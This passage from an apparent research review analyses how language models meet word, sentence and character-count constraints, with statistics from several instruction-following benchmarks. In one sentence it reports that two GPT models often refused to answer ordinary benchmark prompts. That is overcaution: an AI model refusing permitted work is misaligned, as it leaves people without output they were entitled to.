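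When it also had to match two specified sentence lengths, T5 still put about 99% of the phrases in the right sentences, but it got the lengths right only 38.0% and 36.2% of the time. If those successes were independent, both lengths would be right in 14% of stories, so the fall to 18.5% is roughly what these success rates would produce.

The program evidently counts the full stop as a word, since Wang and colleagues accept the eight-word sentence "I had to wait in line forever again." for a target of 9. This doesn't affect the comparison, because both versions of T5 were trained on the same counts.

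The tracker is an ordinary program that reads the story as T5 writes it. In one of the paper's examples, the second sentence of "Hello Everyone! The second sentence is short" (here without a final full stop) must have five words.

| Point in the text | State | Words left |
|---|---|---|
| During "Hello Everyone!" | not satisfied | 5 |
| Before "The" | in progress | 5 |
| Before "second" | in progress | 4 |
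| Before "sentence" | in progress | 3 |
| Before "is" | in progress | 2 |
| Before "short" | in progress | 1 |
| At the end | satisfied | 0 |

The tracker keeps the constraint's state at "not satisfied" while T5 writes the first sentence. When that sentence ends, the tracker changes the state to "in progress" and counts down by one for each new word. At the end of the second sentence, it compares that sentence's length with the target. If they differ, it returns the state to "not satisfied" and records the difference.

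The tracker writes each state as a short string, such as "1 5" for "in progress, five words left". A small added network converts the string into numbers and feeds them into the part of T5 that uses the request when choosing each word. During training, the tracker runs over the human-written stories, and T5 learns from them how sentences end as the count approaches zero. The tracker doesn't block any words or force T5 to stop, so about one sentence in ten still has the wrong length.

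Both versions used the same stories, requests and underlying model, so the gap of 66 percentage points comes from the running count. T5 could usually finish a sentence in a given number of remaining words, but it could not reliably work out that number. This explanation fits its near misses. Without the tracker, T5 came within two words in 89.2% of stories, so it could approximate the length without an exact count. The missing count would also explain why the tracker helped T5 with sentence numbers left out of training.

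The tracker helps only as far as training has taught the model to rely on it. In a harder test, one sentence had to have either a given number of words or a given number of stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), and another sentence had to avoid a given phrase. The tracked model passed only 49.4% of the time, against 23.5% for T5 alone, even though the "or" should make the request easier. In a third of the training examples, the original sentence matched only the stop-word target, and the researchers could fill in a false length. The countdown to that length was then misleading, so these examples did less to train the model to follow it.

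Compliance did not noticeably change how closely the stories resembled the originals. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, was 32.9 without the tracker and 32.6 with it. ROUGE-L is a weak test of quality, though, and in its story about the grocery trip, the model with the tracker wrote twice that the narrator had to wait in line.

### Single sentences from chat models

The chat models that Chen and Wan tested in 2023 had no tracker and no special training for the task. Each prompt asked for one sentence with an exact number of words, from 5 to 30, so the models didn't have to count sentences. The last row below shows how a program that always writes 17 words would do if the targets were evenly spread.

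| Model | Exact accuracy | Average error (words) | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.8% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.3% | 5.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.1% | 7.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 8.10 | 0.68 |
| Vicuna 13B | 4.9% | 8.66 | 0.19 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.4% | 12.75 | 0.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 1.6% | 11.70 | 0.33 |
| Always 17 words | 3.8% | 6.50 | – |

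Most of GPT-4's failures were off by only one word. By the same reasoning as for sentence counts, at most about 11% of its sentences (the average error of 0.60 minus the failure rate of 0.492) were off by two words or more, so at least 89% were within one word of the target. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 52%.

When several sentences need exact lengths, a near miss on any one of them is a failure. If GPT-4 hit each length 50.8% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four sentences right (6, 9, 12 and 15 words) in 6.7% of attempts (0.508⁴).

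Among the open models, only Mistral had a smaller average error than the program that ignores the target. The larger Llama 2 model's sentence lengths followed the targets fairly closely (a correlation of 0.80) but missed them by seven words on average. One guess is that the checker counted an opening line such as "Sure! Here's a sentence with exactly 10 words:", which would add about the same number of words each time. If so, the table understates how well Llama controlled the length of the sentence itself.

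Both Llama models often failed to write a sentence of the requested length, but they were much better at estimating the length of a finished one. When Chen and Wan asked them to count the words in their own outputs, their answers correlated with the program's counts at more than 0.99. This suggests that the models could distinguish long sentences from short ones after writing them, though it doesn't prove that they counted exactly.

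More recent models can keep to short targets, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in tests by Zhan and colleagues, but their success depends on how the request is worded.

### Characters instead of words

In COLLIE, writing a sentence of exactly 82 characters was very difficult for all five models that Yao and colleagues tested, and it remained difficult for GPT-4 after feedback from the checker.

Characters are harder to count than words because a model reads and writes tokens. "Rain fell on the old tin roof." has 7 words and 30 characters. A typical tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, makes each common word one token, together with the space before it. The model then sees something like this:

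| Token | Rain | fell | on | the | old | tin | roof | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with the space before | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Running total of characters | 4 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 29 | 30 |
| Running total of words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

A model can count words by adding one at nearly every token, but to count characters it has to add each token's length, which varies and isn't explicit in the token's identity. A character target also requires more precision, since one character is about 1% of an 82-character sentence, while one word is about 7% of a 15-word sentence. However, a writer who can count characters can adjust the length more easily, because changing "old" to "rusty" adds two characters without disturbing the grammar.

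Yao and colleagues conclude that models count characters more easily within a word than within a sentence. This is very likely true, but the two tasks they compare also differ in the type of constraint. The word task sets a minimum length, such as 15 letters, while the sentence task sets an exact number of characters.

Another COLLIE structure requires a sentence of at least 20 words, each with fewer than six characters. A model can meet the character limit by using short, familiar words, without keeping a running total of characters. But one longer word, such as "garden", makes the whole sentence fail. If each word had a 98% chance of being short enough, all twenty would pass only 67% of the time. Every model scored lower on this structure than on writing one long word.

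The exact length probably makes it harder to write COLLIE's ten-word sentence with fixed words at positions 3, 7 and 10. In an ordinary ten-word sentence, a model that has written nine words may be able to reach ten by adding "today". In COLLIE's sentence the last word is fixed, so the other words have to fill gaps of exactly two, three and two words. The scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the length.

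### Rules that cover every sentence

Newer benchmarks tend to set rules for every sentence rather than a length for a single sentence. IFTrain, the training set that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench, has a template for three paragraphs with a fixed number of sentences in each paragraph and a fixed number of words in each sentence. With two sentences per paragraph, a model must get six lengths right. A model that got each length right as often as GPT-4 did in 2023 would pass 1.7% of the time. To pass half the time, a model would need 89% accuracy per sentence.

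One IFBench template asks for sentences that grow steadily in length. It doesn't set the length of the first sentence or the number of sentences, so a model can make the task much easier by writing only two. Another template asks for three sentences with the same number of characters and no shared words. The model can choose any length for the first sentence, but the other two must then match it to the character. Pyatkin and colleagues publish no separate pass rates for these templates.

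Vasileva publishes rates for single constraints, pooled over her 15 models. Five of her constraint types concern sentence length. The middle column gives invented lengths that would pass. The first row uses a minimum of 10 words, and the second uses limits of at most 6 and at least 12 words.

| Rule | Lengths that pass | Pass rate alone | Pass rate over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum for every sentence | 10, 14, 11 | 98% | 53% |
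| Short and long sentences alternate | 5, 14, 6, 12 | 87% | 38% |
| In some run of sentences, each from the third on is longer than the previous two combined | 3, 4, 8, 13 | 64% | 30% |
| Lengths strictly increase, or strictly decrease | 5, 8, 9, 14 | 52% | 29% |
| Lengths read the same in both directions | 6, 9, 6 | 42% | 14% |

The same models passed 100% of prompts that asked only for an exact number of sentences, so controlling sentence length is harder for them than controlling sentence count. The exception is when a prompt sets only a minimum length, which the models can exceed by a wide margin.

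Strictly increasing lengths also leave room for a margin, yet the models failed almost half the time, probably because the margins add up. A model that starts with 5 words and adds 3 each time to be safe reaches 32 words by its tenth sentence. If it adds only one word each time, any miscount can break the rule. Margins don't add up when lengths alternate, because every short sentence can be equally short. The rule about exceeding the previous two sentences combined requires steeper growth than a simple increase, but only for a run somewhere in the response, and the other sentences can be any length.

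Some passes involved little or no counting. One rule required sentence lengths to read the same forwards and backwards, and in 19.4% of the answers that passed it, the model had copied its earlier sentences in reverse order, which guarantees matching lengths. The share was 83.3% for Llama 3.1 405B and at most 8% for the Claude models. In six cases, models wrote only two sentences and so satisfied two rules that Vasileva had classed as contradictory, one requiring lengths to increase strictly and the other requiring them to alternate.

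The pooled rates also don't show how well the best model did. GPT-5.5 passed 98.4% of single-constraint prompts across all 36 types. Even if all its failures were on these five rules, its average pass rate on them would be at least 88%, assuming each type had the same number of prompts. The pooled 52% pass rate for steadily increasing or decreasing lengths is therefore a poor guide to how the strongest models of 2026 perform.

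Researchers could update the test by Wang and colleagues by asking a model for five sentences with 12 words in the third, and separately for a single sentence of 12 words. The difference in results would show how much harder it is to count words while also keeping track of the sentence number.

### The length of the whole response

A few extra words hardly matter in a long response. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, scored responses by relative error instead of exact matches. Their benchmark sets ten targets from 16 to 8,192 words, each double the last, and states each one as an exact length, a maximum or a minimum. If an output has L words and the target is T, the deviation is

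D = (L − T) / T

and the score for an exact target is

100 × e^(5D) if D < 0, and 100 × e^(−2D) if D ≥ 0

An answer that matches the target length scores 100, and one that is too short loses points faster than one that is too long. The table applies the formula to a sentence-sized target and a much larger one.

| Target | Words written | Deviation | Graded score | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
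| 12 | 11 | −8.3% | 66 | fail |
| 12 | 13 | +8.3% | 85 | fail |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | −0.1% | 99.5 | fail |
| 1,024 | 1,127 | +10.1% | 82 | fail |

Of the 26 models, 23 averaged below 60 on exact targets. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did best with 75.4. Maximums were much easier, with 19 models scoring above 90. Minimums were also easier than exact targets, but less so, with six models above 90. Accuracy also fell as the targets grew. o3-mini's score stayed above 80 for targets of up to 128 words and above 70 up to 2,048, but no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more.

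These scores can't be converted into the share of responses with exactly the right length. A score of 75.4 could come from responses that were all 14% too long, all 6% too short, or a mixture of perfect and very poor. The 13% average deviation of o3-mini includes texts of thousands of words, so comparing it with GPT-4's 2023 results on single sentences is unfair to o3-mini. On a twelve-word sentence, a 13% deviation would be an error of about one and a half words, which is worse than GPT-4's result.

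Zhang and colleagues penalize extra words less than missing ones because a user can delete them. This makes sense for a long report, from which a user can often cut a paragraph. A thirteen-word sentence is harder to shorten, since deleting its last word usually leaves it unfinished.

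## Meeting several constraints at once

A user who wants five sentences, with "rain" in the second and twelve words in the third, has to rewrite any text that gets only two of these right. The user can make such a request harder by adding constraints that a checker can test separately, such as a ban on commas or a required word. The user can also nest constraints, as in "the third word of the second sentence of the last paragraph must be 'rain'". The model has to get the paragraph, the sentence and the word right to meet that single requirement.

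### From one constraint to twelve

Vasileva measured the effect of adding more constraints to a prompt. Each prompt in her Constraint Saturation Evaluation gives a topic, such as renewable energy, and lists 1 to 12 constraints in random order. A program draws the constraints from 36 types and rejects sets with known conflicts. The types include counts of words, sentences and paragraphs, required and forbidden words, tables, bullet lists, sums and logic puzzles. She ran 15 models at temperature 0, without advice on how to plan, and collected 314,108 verdicts on the prompts she meant to be solvable.

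Averaged over models, the per-constraint rate shrinks by a nearly constant factor with each added constraint. For k constraints, her formula is

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

She fitted it to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The all-pass rate falls much faster and roughly follows

all-pass rate = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

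| Constraints per prompt (k) | Per-constraint rate, by the formula | All-pass rate, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 66.4% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 56.4% | 22.5% |
| 6 | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 40.8% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 2.6% |
| 12 | 29.5% | 1.4% |

The two rates are the same by definition when there is only one constraint, and the measured value was 70.7%. With eight constraints, they were 40.7% and 5.7%.

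These smooth curves are averages over very different models. In the table below, the middle columns give per-constraint rates, and the last column gives the number of constraints at which the all-pass rate first drops below half.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 12 | All-pass rate below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
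| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

Vasileva counts 12 of the 15 models as falling below half at three constraints or fewer. Her full table matches this count, with one model below half at a single constraint, seven more dropping below it at two, and four more at three.

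A 50% target is low if other software has to use the answers. For a target of 90% compliance, Vasileva estimates that most models can handle one or two constraints and GPT-5.5 about six. Her own figures imply that they can handle fewer. With six constraints per prompt, GPT-5.5 meets 85.8% of the individual constraints, and the share of prompts on which it meets all six can't be higher than that. It does reach the target with two constraints, because it misses only 4% of them, so at most 8% of the prompts contain a miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only other model that reaches 90% with even one constraint.

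The ranking also depends on each model's token limit. Vasileva allowed Claude 4.7 Opus 16,384 tokens per answer and the other models 4,096. With the same limit as the others, Claude ranked tenth instead of second. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi lost points for leaving out the answer tags.

*ULTRABENCH* (Yun, Peng and Shang, 2025) uses far more constraints, about 75 per prompt, all checked by a program. Each set comes from a web text that a program had altered to fit more constraints, so at least one text met them all. Seven models met 70% to 80% of the constraints when they received the full list at once, but none met a whole list. If failures were independent, a model would have to meet each constraint 99.1% of the time to meet the full list on half of such prompts.

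### Which constraints suffer most

Vasileva compared constraint types by dividing each type's pass rate at k constraints by its pass rate when used alone, then fitting a straight line. Each added constraint lowers the pass rate by 7.3% of its initial value for the types she calls structural and by 3.6% for those she calls lexical, a ratio of 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3). Her lexical group includes two rules about the first letters of sentences, which are structural by this report's definition, so regrouping them would probably widen the difference.

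The pattern is easiest to see in constraints that the models almost always met when each stood alone:

| Constraint | Pass rate alone | Pass rate over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden word | 98% | 90% |
| Several required words | 98% | 80% |
| A different last word in every sentence | 99% | 59% |
| An exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| First letters of sentences that spell a word | 99% | 50% |
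| An exact number of paragraphs, with a minimum number of sentences in each | 100% | 40% |

A model can avoid one word whatever else the prompt demands, but any rule that makes it add, split or drop a sentence can make it miss a required sentence count. Vasileva similarly suggests that pass rates fall most for constraints the model has to track throughout the text. As evidence, she found that constraint types with a large gap between partial credit and pass rate tend to decline fastest (a correlation of −0.58). The forbidden letter does not fit this pattern, since its gap is among the largest, at 49 percentage points, yet it keeps 95% of its initial pass rate with eight or more constraints.

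Some of the decline may come from errors in the checkers. In an audit of near misses, Vasileva found that her sentence splitter treated JSON, tables and bullet lists as prose. This accounted for 33% to 59% of the sampled failures on rules about sentence order or length. She repaired those checkers and a few others, but her list of repairs doesn't include the checker for exact sentence counts.

If that checker has the same fault, the fault would cause more errors in larger sets of constraints. Six of the other 35 constraint types call for a table, a list, a code block or JSON. A prompt with a sentence-count constraint has a 17% chance of including at least one of these six if it has two constraints in total, and a 77% chance if it has eight, ignoring rejected sets. Even with a perfect sentence splitter, it would be unclear whether a user who asks for six sentences and a bullet list wants the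 bullets counted.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the all-pass rate is approximately the product of the per-constraint pass rates. At eight constraints, the pooled per-constraint rate is 0.407, which gives a product of 0.407⁸, or 0.08%. The measured all-pass rate is 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

Averaging over models explains part of the gap. Take two invented models whose failures are independent, each answering prompts with eight constraints:

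| | Per-constraint rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 16.8% |
| Model B | 20% | 0.0003% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 8.4% |
| Prediction from the average, 0.5⁸ | – | 0.4% |

The prediction is too low by a factor of more than 20, even though the assumption holds for both models. Nearly all the passes come from model A, and averaging the two models obscures how much better it performs.

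Differences in difficulty can also widen the gap, but only if easy constraints tend to appear together. Suppose model A meets 95% of easy constraints and 65% of hard ones, which still averages 80%. If half its prompts contain only easy constraints and half only hard ones, it meets every constraint in 34.8% of prompts. If every prompt has four easy and four hard constraints, that figure is 14.5%, which is less than the 16.8% in the table. Vasileva's program mixes easy and hard types at random, so difficulty should explain little of the gap in her data, except where rejecting conflicting sets happens to group similar types.

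Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power before averaging is a fairer test and gives 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. The remaining gap suggests that failures cluster within prompts.

Vasileva measured clustering with φ, the correlation between the verdicts on two constraints in the same prompt. It is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Across 601 pairs of constraint types, φ averaged 0.067, and 54% of the values were within 0.05 of zero. Even a correlation this small can matter when a prompt has eight constraints, because they form 28 pairs. The third row below assumes this correlation for every pair, using the beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of passing varies from prompt to prompt.

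| Assumption for eight constraints | All-pass rate |
|---|---|
| One pooled rate, independent failures | 0.08% |
| Each model's own rate, independent failures | 1.5% |
| Each model's own rate, φ = 0.067 for every pair | about 2.7% |
| Measured | 5.7% |

Vasileva's method probably hides much of the remaining dependence. For each pair of constraint types, she took the median φ across models, which removes any pattern confined to a minority of models. Three models often left out the answer tags, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro often refused to answer. Either problem can cause a response to fail most of a prompt's constraints at once.

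The two strongest models don't fit the product rule either. At six constraints, GPT-5.5's per-constraint rate predicts an all-pass rate of 40%, but the actual rate was at least 50%. For Claude 4.7 Opus at five constraints, the predicted rate is 33% and the actual rate was also at least 50%. The product is therefore better read as a conservative estimate than as evidence that models pass or fail each constraint independently.

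Vasileva also reports that models meet all of a prompt's constraints more often than an independence baseline predicts, by 26 percentage points with one constraint and 1 point with eleven. The 26-point gap must be an artefact, because a single constraint has no others to depend on. Her baseline appears to use each constraint's average success rate across prompts with any number of constraints, which is too low for prompts with only a few.

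### When one error fails several constraints

Constraints can fail together because they depend on the same feature of the text. For example, if a prompt asks for exactly five sentences whose first letters spell STORM, a model that writes only four sentences fails both requirements. In Vasileva's data, the verdicts on these two types of constraint are correlated, with a φ of 0.50. The φ for two rules about the numbers that appear in the text is 0.49. When she grouped constraint types by the feature they depend on, pairs within a group had an average absolute φ of 0.113, compared with 0.058 for other pairs.

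This kind of dependence helps the all-pass rate. If two constraints have pass rates p and q, the chance of meeting both is

pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With pass rates of 54% for the sentence count and 50% for the spelled word, both constraints would be met 27% of the time if failures were independent, and 39% of the time with a correlation of φ = 0.50. Positive correlations make joint success more common, so the helpful pairs are the positively correlated ones. Vasileva looked for helpful pairs among the negative correlations, which make joint success rarer. She found only one below −0.05 and concluded that no choice of constraints could soften the decline, which doesn't follow. Few users can choose their requirements for convenience, so this matters mostly to people who design tests.

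Some constraints interfere with each other. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSAIC, a benchmark that attaches 1 to 20 constraints to requests for business texts such as marketing emails and product reviews. In most of the models tested, answers that included the required keywords were less likely to reach a target readability score. The correlation was −0.32 for Mixtral and −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B. Required words such as "convenience" and "nutrition" have several syllables, and the readability score penalizes long words.

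They also found that some constraints share features. For Qwen3 8B, keeping paragraphs short and keeping the body to two or three paragraphs had a correlation of 0.78. Near-independence therefore depends on the constraint types and the model. Vasileva removed directly conflicting pairs before testing, and few of her constraint types set a style target that a required word could violate.

### Constraints inside other constraints

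*LexInstructEval* varies both the number of constraints and how deeply they are nested. The depth is the number of steps in each triplet's path. Counting the sentences of an answer takes one step, and finding the last word of the second sentence takes two. The benchmark grades items as easy, medium or hard using a score that depends on the kind of selection and rises with longer paths, stricter comparisons and more complex targets. A multiplier raises the score for items with more constraints.

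| Model | All items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 70.2% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | below 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | below 20% |

These are strict scores from 2025. Hard items make up 44% of the set, so o3 must have passed about 86% of the other items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 65%. The hard grade can't be used to separate the effect of nesting from that of the number of constraints, because both raise an item's difficulty score.

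*LexInstructEval* separates the effects of path length and number of instructions in a further analysis of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which plots accuracy against both. For both models, an extra level of nesting typically lowered accuracy more than an extra instruction. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped sharply as soon as the paths got longer, while o3's dropped much less.

But one extra level isn't obviously comparable with one extra instruction. Longer paths also tend to end at smaller units, such as words and letters, so part of the effect may come from the difficulty of handling those units. A better test would keep the final requirement the same, for example by asking for "rain" anywhere in the text, then in the second sentence, then in the second sentence of the last paragraph.

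Nesting is also common in data formats, where a requirement may apply to only one field or section. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) examined 1,232 prompt templates from applications on GitHub. About half specified a structured format, and 68% of those nested one requirement inside another. Only 25 templates nested requirements three or more levels deep.

The benchmark has 600 prompts, with 150 at each depth from 0 to 3. At depth 0, every constraint applies to the whole response. Constraints at each further level apply to a part of it, such as a section under a heading or one item in a list. One prompt requires a news brief as a JSON object with two fields. The headline must contain "report" and "policy" and be at most 60 characters long, and the "bullets" field must be a list of three items of at most 15 words each.

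The checker works down through these parts, parsing the response as JSON, extracting the headline, and then searching only the headline for the two words. An ordinary checker would accept "policy" anywhere in the response. If this checker can't find a part, it marks that part and everything inside it as failed.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
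| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

These are all-pass rates. Mao and Chen attribute the fall to nesting, but the number of constraints also grows with depth. The example they print for depth 0 has one constraint, and the one for depth 3 has at least six. The examples for depths 1 and 2 have four each, yet between those depths GPT-5.5's rate falls by 6 percentage points and Gemini's by 24. Depth therefore probably matters apart from the number of constraints, although one example per level is weak evidence.

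For every model, more than half of the loss comes at depth 1, where prompts first require a structured format. A strict parser could be part of the reason. The checker code that Mao and Chen print for their news example passes the whole response to a JSON parser, which would reject valid JSON inside a code block. Zhan and colleagues found many failures of this kind in their own JSON test.

The pass rates for individual constraint types also suggest that the outer format was the main problem. Character limits were the hardest type, with a pass rate of 53.5% over the seven models, but the average per-constraint rate over all types was only about 40%. The hardest type can't have an above-average pass rate if both rates cover the same cases, so the rates by type presumably leave out constraints whose part of the response the checker couldn't find. If so, GPT-5.5 met 98.3% of sentence-count constraints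 and 96.7% of word-count constraints when the surrounding structure was right.

Failures on nested constraints are dependent by design, because if an outer part is missing, every constraint inside it fails too. At depth 3, GPT-5.5 met 66.9% of its constraints overall and met all of them in 35.3% of prompts. Each prompt had six or more constraints, so if failures were independent, it would have met all of them in at most 9% of prompts.

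For Gemini 3 Flash, the overall per-constraint rate (24.1%) is lower than the all-pass rate (33.2%). This is possible only because the prompts have different numbers of constraints. The per-constraint rate pools constraints from all prompts, so the long, deep prompts that Gemini failed as a whole count for more than the short ones it passed.

### Does the order of the constraints matter?

A user with ten requirements might hope to protect the most important one by putting it first or last. The evidence on this appears to conflict:

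| Benchmark | Constraints per prompt | Models | Reported effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULTRABENCH | about 75 | three, with 7 or 8 billion parameters | later constraints do better |
| MOSAIC | 1 to 20 | seven | earlier constraints do better in four models, later ones in three |
| Constraint Saturation Evaluation | 2 to 12 | 15 | almost none |

Vasileva also cites *Order Matters* (2025), a study of constraint order, for effects of up to 25%.

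Yun and colleagues shuffled the constraints in 1,080 prompts and compared accuracy by relative position. They describe a clear bias in favour of later constraints, but accuracy stayed between roughly 69% and 73%. Vasileva also shuffled her constraints and, for each number of constraints, calculated the correlation between a constraint's position and whether it was met. The correlation averaged 0.029 in absolute value. At eight constraints, a correlation of that size corresponds to a difference of about 4 percentage points between the first position and the last. The two effects are therefore about the same size, although Yun and colleagues call theirs clear and Vasileva calls hers negligible.

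The two results differ mainly in direction. All three models favoured later constraints in ULTRABENCH, whereas the sign of Vasileva's correlation changed with the number of constraints. Her figures appear to pool all 15 models. If some models favour early constraints and others late ones, as Purpura and colleagues report, these tendencies would largely cancel out in a pooled correlation. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would show whether this happened.

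MOSAIC's own measure has a different weakness. It pools lists of different lengths, so its figure for position 1 draws on every prompt, while its figure for position 20 draws only on prompts with 20 constraints. Suppose position has no effect, but compliance falls evenly from 95% in prompts with one constraint to 85% in prompts with 20. The measure would still show 90% at position 1 and 85% at position 20, a false five-point advantage for early constraints.

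This could partly explain why the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did better on early constraints, but it can't easily explain why Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. Gemini's and Claude's performance also spiked at position 19 and dropped abruptly at position 20. This may be partly noise, since only about 200 of the 4,000 prompts have a twentieth constraint.

Random shuffling also can't show whether a particular arrangement helps, because it averages over all of them. When Yun and colleagues grouped constraints by kind instead of listing them without structure, the per-constraint rate rose for all seven models, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. Grouping a long list of requirements is therefore an easy improvement, though with 75 constraints per prompt the all-pass rate stayed at zero.

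## Why models miss the target

When a user asks for a sentence of 12 words and the model writes 13, the error could have arisen in at least five ways. More than one may be at work in the same answer, but each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model misreads the request | The output fits some other request, and clearer wording or an example helps |
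| It cannot count | It also miscounts finished text |
| It loses the count while writing | It counts finished text correctly, and a running count from outside helps |
| It commits to words too early | The count is right, but the sentence cannot end well in the words that remain |
| It does not check its work | A second look catches the error |

### Misreading the request

Misreading the instruction is a poor explanation for the stronger models' failures. In 2023, GPT-4's sentence lengths already rose almost exactly in step with the targets, and most of its failures were off by one word, so it must have processed the requested number correctly. Misreading is harder to rule out for the weakest open models, such as Falcon 7B, whose sentence counts hardly changed with the number requested.

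Chen and Wan suspected that models give too little attention to the prompt once they start writing. Attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it generates the next one. They estimated how much each earlier token contributed to the next one in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In nearly every layer, the tokens of the answer so far contributed much more on average than the tokens of the instruction or the required keywords. When Chen and Wan increased the attention to the keywords, the share of sentences that included all of them rose from 82.2% to 88.9% for Llama and from 80.4% to 89.0% for Mistral.

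Both experiments covered only keywords, and the remedy probably wouldn't work for counts. More attention to "rain" makes the model more likely to write that word, but increasing attention to "12" gives it no information about how many words it has written.

Vasileva takes a wide gap between average partial credit and pass rate as a sign that models understand a constraint but fail to follow it. The gap is 2 percentage points for required words but at least 20 for several constraints on sentences. The last column below divides the gap by the failure rate, which gives the average credit of a failing answer.

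| Constraint | Pass rate over all prompts | Average score | Credit of a failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact number of sentences | 54% | 74% | 0.43 |
| A minimum length for every sentence | 53% | 78% | 0.53 |
| Short and long sentences alternate | 38% | 68% | 0.48 |
| Sentence lengths strictly increase or decrease | 29% | 63% | 0.48 |
| No word appears twice | 28% | 79% | 0.70 |

A score of about 0.5 doesn't show that a model understood a constraint if an answer that ignored it would score as high. For example, if the program scores steadily increasing lengths by the share of steps that go in the right direction, sentences in random order would score about half. Similarly, most of the words in any short paragraph appear only once, whether or not the writer tried to avoid repetition. (Vasileva describes the constraint on repetition, which has the largest gap, as "counting words",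 but her own list defines it as a ban on repeated words.) To interpret the gaps, an evaluator would need to score answers to the same prompts with the constraint removed.

### Counting a finished text

Chen and Wan had the open models count the words and sentences in their own outputs. The larger Llama 2 model's counts correlated with the true counts at 0.998 for words and 0.907 for sentences, although most of those outputs had missed their targets.

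The model can't have produced these correlations by repeating the requested number, because the targets correlated with the actual lengths at only 0.80 for words and 0.72 for sentences. The smaller Llama model's sentence counts are more doubtful, because they correlated with the true counts at 0.77, barely above the targets' 0.75.

A high correlation still doesn't mean that the counts were exact. Even if the model didn't consistently count too high or too low, its typical error would depend on how widely the true lengths vary. If they have a standard deviation σ and the correlation is r, the error that remains around the best straight line is

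σ × √(1 − r²)

If the true lengths had a standard deviation of 10 words, a correlation of 0.998 would leave a typical error of about 0.7 words. For sentences, a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.907 would leave an error of about 2. The larger Llama model could therefore estimate a sentence's length far better than it could write to that length, but its estimates may often have been off by one word. The exact-match rate of its counts would have shown how often they were wrong.

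Would a model that counted better also write to length better? Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, tested this on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using requests for total lengths of 10 to 4,000 words. One kind of training was reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each output and the training raises the probability of high-scoring outputs. For an output of L words and a target of T, the score was

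max(0, 1 − |L − T| / T)

For the other kind, the researchers gave the model one of its own outputs, asked it to count the words, and trained it to produce the correct number.

Training on counting alone barely changed how well the models wrote to a requested length. On LIFEBENCH's graded score, Qwen2.5 3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama 3.2 3B from 40.9 to 40.7. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average of the four models from 46.2 to 64.1. It worked about 4 points better on models that had already practised counting, and the average was higher still, at 73.6, when the two kinds of training ran together.

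So counting a finished text and writing to length seem to be separate skills, though the first may help a model learn the second. Zhang, Du and colleagues report another effect that could explain some of the improvement. Reinforcement learning alone soon narrowed the range of outputs the model tried, while the combined training kept it wider. Adding an unrelated second task might have done the same, so using one as a control would show how much of the gain came from counting.

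### Keeping count while writing

A model might count the words in a finished sentence correctly but still lose count while writing one. Wang and colleagues found good evidence for this when they attached a tracker to T5. The running count it supplied brought most of T5's sentences to the right length. More recent work has looked for such a count inside models.

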